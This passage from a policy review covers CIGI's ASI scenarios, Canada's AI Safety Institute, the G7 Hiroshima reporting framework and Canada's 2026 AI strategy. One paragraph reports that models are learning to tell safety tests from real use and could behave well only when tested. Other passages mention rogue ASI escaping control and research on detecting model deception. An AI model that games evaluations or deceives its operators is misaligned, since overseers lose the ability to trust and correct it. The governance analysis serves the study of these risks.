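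The Rogue ASI group considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy the world's electronics, but recognized that this would cause mass starvation and preferred prevention by treaty. Several members suggested that simpler AI agents could monitor compliance, so that the treaty would keep working even if its parties stopped cooperating. Another participant compared preparing for ASI to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with baby carriages. Stockpiles and offline records would likewise be useful in other disasters.

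In the closing session, participants asked for clear measures of AI progress, with agreed responses for when AI crossed a threshold. One said that "the riskiest scenarios were ones for which ASI was in fewest hands", and the appendix's opening summary particularly emphasizes distributed control.

This may conflict with the initiative's plan for a single joint lab. The two are compatible if "distributed" means that several governments share control of one system, or that control of it is spread across its physical infrastructure, as the American Hyperpower group suggested, but not if it means that many developers should each have their own ASI. More developers would make tyranny less likely, but each could lose control of its system. The participant's remark applies best to scenarios in which people control ASI, because nobody controls a rogue ASI.

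The workshop can't show how common any of these views are. The organizers invited a small group, and the appendix mostly reports what "some" or "several" people thought. Nobody assigned probabilities to the scenarios, so governments can't use the scenarios to decide which risk deserves the most money.

In a larger American survey of security professionals, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. But 72 percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, more than any other, according to the full report, the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The survey supports the authors' concern about catastrophe, although misuse by adversaries is already serious in the AI Stall scenario.

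### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

AI can already do part of what the scenarios describe for 2030. In Precarious Precipice, agents complete coding tasks that take experts several hours or days. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a similar ability. Its researchers estimate how long human experts need for each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

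Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cited The Information.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift these lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the low end, a 40-hour result would still be about 17 hours, or roughly two working days. A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work, but leading models now often do what the authors described.

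AI models are weaker at tasks where success is hard to check, which fits the bottlenecks in the Precarious Precipice scenario. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on skills that matter for AI research. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

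Other evidence suggests that these bottlenecks may not slow AI for long. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. If the estimate is right, AI in late 2026 is somewhere between Precarious Precipice and the accelerating path to AGI that the authors skipped.

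Precarious Precipice assumes that AI becomes much more reliable and that people can mostly control it. The assumption about control looks too optimistic. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, warned that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities (Fattahi 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Models were also learning to tell safety tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass as controllable, and companies might then trust it with critical work. That danger doesn't require AGI. It comes from fast progress combined with poor control, a combination the scenarios leave out.

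## Proposals for Canada and the G7

The initiative's treaty would need the agreement of most of the world, but da Mota also wrote about what Canada could do without waiting for a treaty. In two articles for Tech Policy Press, he and his colleagues asked Canada to focus its new AI safety institute on the gravest risks and to use its year chairing the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, to strengthen a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers.

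### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on November 12, 2024, with C$50 million from that year's federal budget. The same budget gave 40 times as much, C$2 billion, to computing capacity for AI, according to figures Cass-Beggs cited in April 2024. The institute, which has no regulatory power, is meant to fund research and inform policy, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*.

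Da Mota and Cass-Beggs reviewed the launch a month later. The institute has two research streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs one, which gives grants to scientists at Canada's three main AI research centres and other labs. The National Research Council, a federal agency, runs the other, which covers cybersecurity and international AI safety. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected some of the council's projects to be classified, so outsiders can judge the CIFAR stream much more easily.

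They wanted the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to focus mainly on severe risks that countries can only address together, such as loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI. They argued that this would protect Canadians and give Canada a central place in international talks. The government had a wider range of risks in mind, and at the launch it mentioned disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

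They also asked the institute to spend part of its research money on governance. Engineers can estimate how dangerous a system is, but they can't settle who should be allowed to approve it, how much danger the public should accept in exchange for its benefits, or how governments should respond together in an emergency. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs wanted lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars to work on those questions. In April, Cass-Beggs had also asked for a central government body to turn the institute's research into policy, a request that he and da Mota did not repeat in December.

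Last, they suggested that Canada build smaller AI systems that are safe by design, meaning that developers make safety part of how the system works instead of adding safeguards at the end. They expected the next generation of general-purpose AI to cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, which made Canada an unlikely home for the next OpenAI or Anthropic. Building smaller systems makes sense for a country with strong researchers and less money, but it would do little about dangerous systems built elsewhere unless foreign developers adopted the Canadian methods.

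### What the institute has funded

CIFAR received $27 million for its stream, according to Hemmadi's *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (2025). In June 2025, Brooks's *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* reported that the first ten projects each got $100,000 for one year. In one of them, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is studying the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. This is relevant to loss of control because operators would need to notice if a model was deceiving them. Other projects cover foreign interference, leaks of private training data and the alignment of AI with human values, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

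The next grants gave two research networks $700,000 each over two years, one to protect courts from AI-generated evidence and the other to reduce bias against dialects, according to Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. Both problems are real, but neither is a global catastrophe, and the two networks get more in total than the first ten projects did.

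In February 2026, CIFAR (2026) committed $1 million to an international project on AI alignment, and its program reached 16 projects. A cohort of eight projects also brought in sociologists, economists and specialists in Indigenous governance. CIFAR highlighted their work on Indigenous data, the certification of AI for professional roles and the protection of democracy from persuasive AI. This work partly meets the request for governance research, but CIFAR did not highlight the harder international questions, such as who may permit a dangerous system.

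### The Hiroshima Process

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 started the Hiroshima Process and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions cover matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting, information sharing and security. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who was applying the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

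The OECD responded with a long questionnaire about how organizations find and manage risks. Completing it is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questionnaire opened in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Just before Canada hosted the G7 leaders that June, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) argued in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* that the framework was imperfect but worth building on. They knew of no other transparency scheme with as much support from states and companies, especially from the United States and its leading developers.

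The flaw they identified is that nobody evaluates the answers. A company that completes the form gets recognition under the Hiroshima brand even if its facts are wrong or its safety practices are poor. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* noted that the OECD says a listing is not an endorsement or certification. But companies presumably want the brand because it makes them look responsible.

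Da Mota and colleagues proposed that G7 governments could make reporting mandatory for organizations that develop or deploy AI in their countries, either by law or as a condition of government contracts or funding. They also proposed that a country that preferred to keep control of the reports could set up a compatible national system.

The other remedy was a council with members from different sectors to review the submissions. It would publish the best practices it found, suggest improvements to the code and the questionnaire, and advise governments on how to turn what they learned into compatible policies. The OECD already does a little of this. In 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito examined how 20 of the reporting organizations identified and managed risks. The council would also assess the submissions and tell organizations how to improve.

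### One company's report

Suppose a company in Toronto develops a model that is good at biology. The company writes on the form that outside experts test its models for dangerous uses. In fact, one consultant spent two days on the latest model and never asked it about pathogens.

Under the current system, the OECD publishes the report and lists the company under the Hiroshima brand. A hospital considering buying the model may take the listing as a good sign. The company did not have to fill in the form.

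Suppose both remedies are in place, and Canada requires a report from every company that bids for federal AI contracts. The council compares one bidder's answers with those of its competitors, who name their testers, describe the tests and say which results would stop a release. It recommends that the bidder do the same and that the questionnaire ask every company for these details. G7 governments can then write the requirement into their own purchasing rules.

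Mandatory reporting and the council would each be much weaker alone. Nobody would evaluate the additional reports without a council, and the companies that most want to avoid its review could do so if reporting were voluntary.

Even together, they would catch vague answers more easily than false ones. The Toronto company, for example, could invent a team of testers. Da Mota and colleagues wanted "verifiable information sharing", but they didn't propose giving the council the power to demand test records or to take the brand away from a company that lied. Without a power like these, the council would have to take a company's word for most things.

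The remedies would also place no binding duties on states, unlike the initiative's Framework Convention. Da Mota and colleagues called this a piecemeal approach. They thought the politics of 2025 allowed little more, and hoped that shared information would help later agreements.

### What happened at the summit

At their summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, the G7 leaders adopted neither remedy. Their main AI statement was about prosperity. They announced a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help small businesses adopt it. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) found that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions. Canada and Britain did agree on a partnership between their safety institutes.

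Think tanks' advice to the summit had also left out the proposal. CIGI published Think7's *T7 Canada Communiqué* (2025), in which a task force on AI and quantum technology recommended that the G7 monitor competition in the AI market and made two other recommendations, both about quantum technology. The preamble, however, warned that automated AI research could create new global risks.

### Canada's 2026 strategy

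In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released on June 4, 2026, the Government of Canada promised $50 million to expand the safety institute so that it could track emerging risks and evaluate AI models openly. Britain had launched its own institute with £100 million (about $170 million), more than three times as much, according to the Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*.

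The government also promised to support Canadian models with "safety at their core". It praised LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safe-by-design AI that can oversee other companies' agents. This is close to what da Mota and Cass-Beggs had asked for, although the government also wants Canadian companies to compete at the frontier. The similarity doesn't show that their article had any influence, since Bengio is a much better-known advocate of the idea.

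The strategy does not mention the Hiroshima Process. It includes plans for a certification program for trustworthy AI products, which could give buyers the kind of outside check that the reporting framework lacks. But it does not require frontier developers to report how they manage catastrophic risks.

The government's main goal is to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It set aside $500 million for a regional program to speed up adoption and commercialization, ten times what it promised the safety institute.

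Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* praised Canada's approach for legally limiting the government's own use of AI, but objected that the rules for private companies are mostly voluntary and that nothing in the strategy governs the development of AGI. It also conceded that mid-sized countries have little control over AGI, which limits what any of da Mota's proposals for Canada could achieve alone.

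In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Marijan, a senior fellow at CIGI, said the government should name the international forums it meant to lead. A year earlier, da Mota and colleagues at CIGI had suggested one such forum.

### The reporting framework now

Reporting is still voluntary. On May 28, 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the questionnaire. Model developers, application developers and organizations that only use AI now get different questions, and some questions cover AI agents.

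More than 50 organizations pledged to complete the new form, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round, are not on the launch list. They may still be reporting, since organizations can submit at any time.

Organizations that made a pledge have also not necessarily published a report. According to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, 25 organizations had published reports by May 4, 2026. That is the same number as in the first round. The OECD asked for new submissions by September 1 for its next review. The new version may well bring in more organizations, but the OECD did not announce a council to assess their reports.

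### The case for voluntary reporting and fast adoption

In its press release, the OECD (2026) argued reasonably for keeping the scheme light, saying that a simpler form would help smaller companies take part and that comparable reports build trust and spread good practices. A mandate could also take away the framework's main strength, because American companies might share less if their answers could be used against them, and Washington might withdraw its support if other countries used the framework to regulate those companies.

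A Just Security article argued that Canada's softer rules could adapt faster than European law and cost companies less. It also warned that companies may break voluntary promises under commercial pressure. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because the pressure is greatest when a company is about to release a powerful model ahead of its rivals.

The argument for rapid adoption is partly about independence. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, warned in September 2026 that the country would have to "rent" AI from its neighbours if it didn't build its own (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or 'rent' from neighbours, AI minister says*). Delay can also lead to deaths. The strategy cites a Toronto hospital where unexpected deaths on a ward fell by 26 percent after staff began using an AI system that warns them when patients are about to get worse.

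But a hospital warning system is very different from a frontier model, and a reporting duty for frontier developers alone would not cover it. The proposal by Da Mota and colleagues is open to this objection because it would apply to organizations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. A narrower duty would avoid most of the cost.

Regulation also doesn't seem to be the main thing keeping Canadian businesses from adopting AI. Of those that hadn't adopted it, 78 percent told Statistics Canada they didn't see how it would help with what they sell. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, according to a study the government cites, so credible safety checks might even speed up adoption.

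### Da Mota's work since CIGI

At the Canadian SHIELD Institute, da Mota has written mostly about how Canada can control and use AI. According to Sahar (2026), in *AI Governance*, he described sovereignty at a Toronto conference in May 2026 as a country's power to govern its digital infrastructure and apply its own laws there, and argued that Canada currently has no real power of this kind. As an example, a hospital data scientist at the conference said that American authorities can order a cloud company incorporated in the United States to hand over data stored in Canada.

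The federal government has since tightened its definition of sovereign computing. Providers must now have ultimate Canadian ownership and keep data in Canada. Geist (2026) argued in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that the new definition still falls short on control of data.

Da Mota has also written recently about defence and public services. Queen's University lists an article with Colonel Adam Moore on how the Canadian Armed Forces should adopt AI, a brief with Laurent Carbonneau on industries that serve both civilian and military needs, and a framework with Shirley Anne Scharf for trustworthy AI in public services.

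Much of this continues his work at CIGI. His job there already included national security, and he helped run the workshop with the Privy Council Office. He had also written about how libraries could adopt AI without giving up control to its suppliers, and he still sits on several international standards committees.

Da Mota's emphasis has moved from preventing a global catastrophe to strengthening Canada, though he has not presented this as a change of mind. The scenarios report, with its warnings about ASI, was published under his name after he had joined SHIELD. The two concerns are also connected in practice, because a country that can't enforce its own laws on the data centres in its territory would struggle to enforce a treaty there.
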